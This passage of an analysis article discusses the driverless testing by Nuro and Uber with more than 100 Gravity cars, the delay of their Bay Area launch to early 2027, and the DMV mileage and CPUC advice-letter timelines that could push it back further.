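The announcement came on 24 November. More than 100 Gravitys are part of this phase, according to Kothari, but not necessarily all driving empty at the same time. The partners do not appear to have published how many run without an operator on a given day, or how far they have driven.

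Employees are due to take the first driverless rides in the coming months, but as of 5 December the partners do not appear to have announced that these rides have begun. The partners plan to add more Bay Area cities in 2027, and Maxwell reported that Houston should follow as the next American market that year.

The public launch has also been delayed. In October 2025, Bloomberg reported that Uber was preparing to offer driverless rides in the Bay Area in 2026. In May 2026, Electrek still gave late 2026 as the date, but the November announcement moved the launch to the first quarter of 2027.

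No partner appears to have given a reason for the delay. Nuro already had the permit it needed for driverless testing, so testing more likely started late because the company needed longer to prepare the upgraded cars. A short delay is not evidence that the system is unsafe, and removing the operators early to meet a date would be worse.

Permits could delay the launch further. The DMV requires 50,000 driverless miles and may count only those driven by the Gravity. If so, 20 cars each driving 50 miles a day would reach the total in 50 days, by mid-January. Five cars would take 200 days, until June. The DMV would then need time to review the application.

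The CPUC's review could take longer. For driverless deployment, a company has to file an "advice letter", which staff review before drafting a resolution for the commissioners to vote on. Cruise filed the first one on 5 November 2021, according to the CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*, and the commissioners approved it about seven months later, in June 2022. To get approval by the end of March 2027 at that pace, Nuro would have had to file by the end of August 2026, almost three months before it announced driverless tests.

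Paid driverless rides in the first quarter look unlikely unless the CPUC works faster now that it has reviewed several of these applications, or Nuro has already filed one without announcing it. The partners could still open the service to the public on time by offering free driverless rides under a CPUC driverless pilot permit, if Nuro obtains one, and start charging later.
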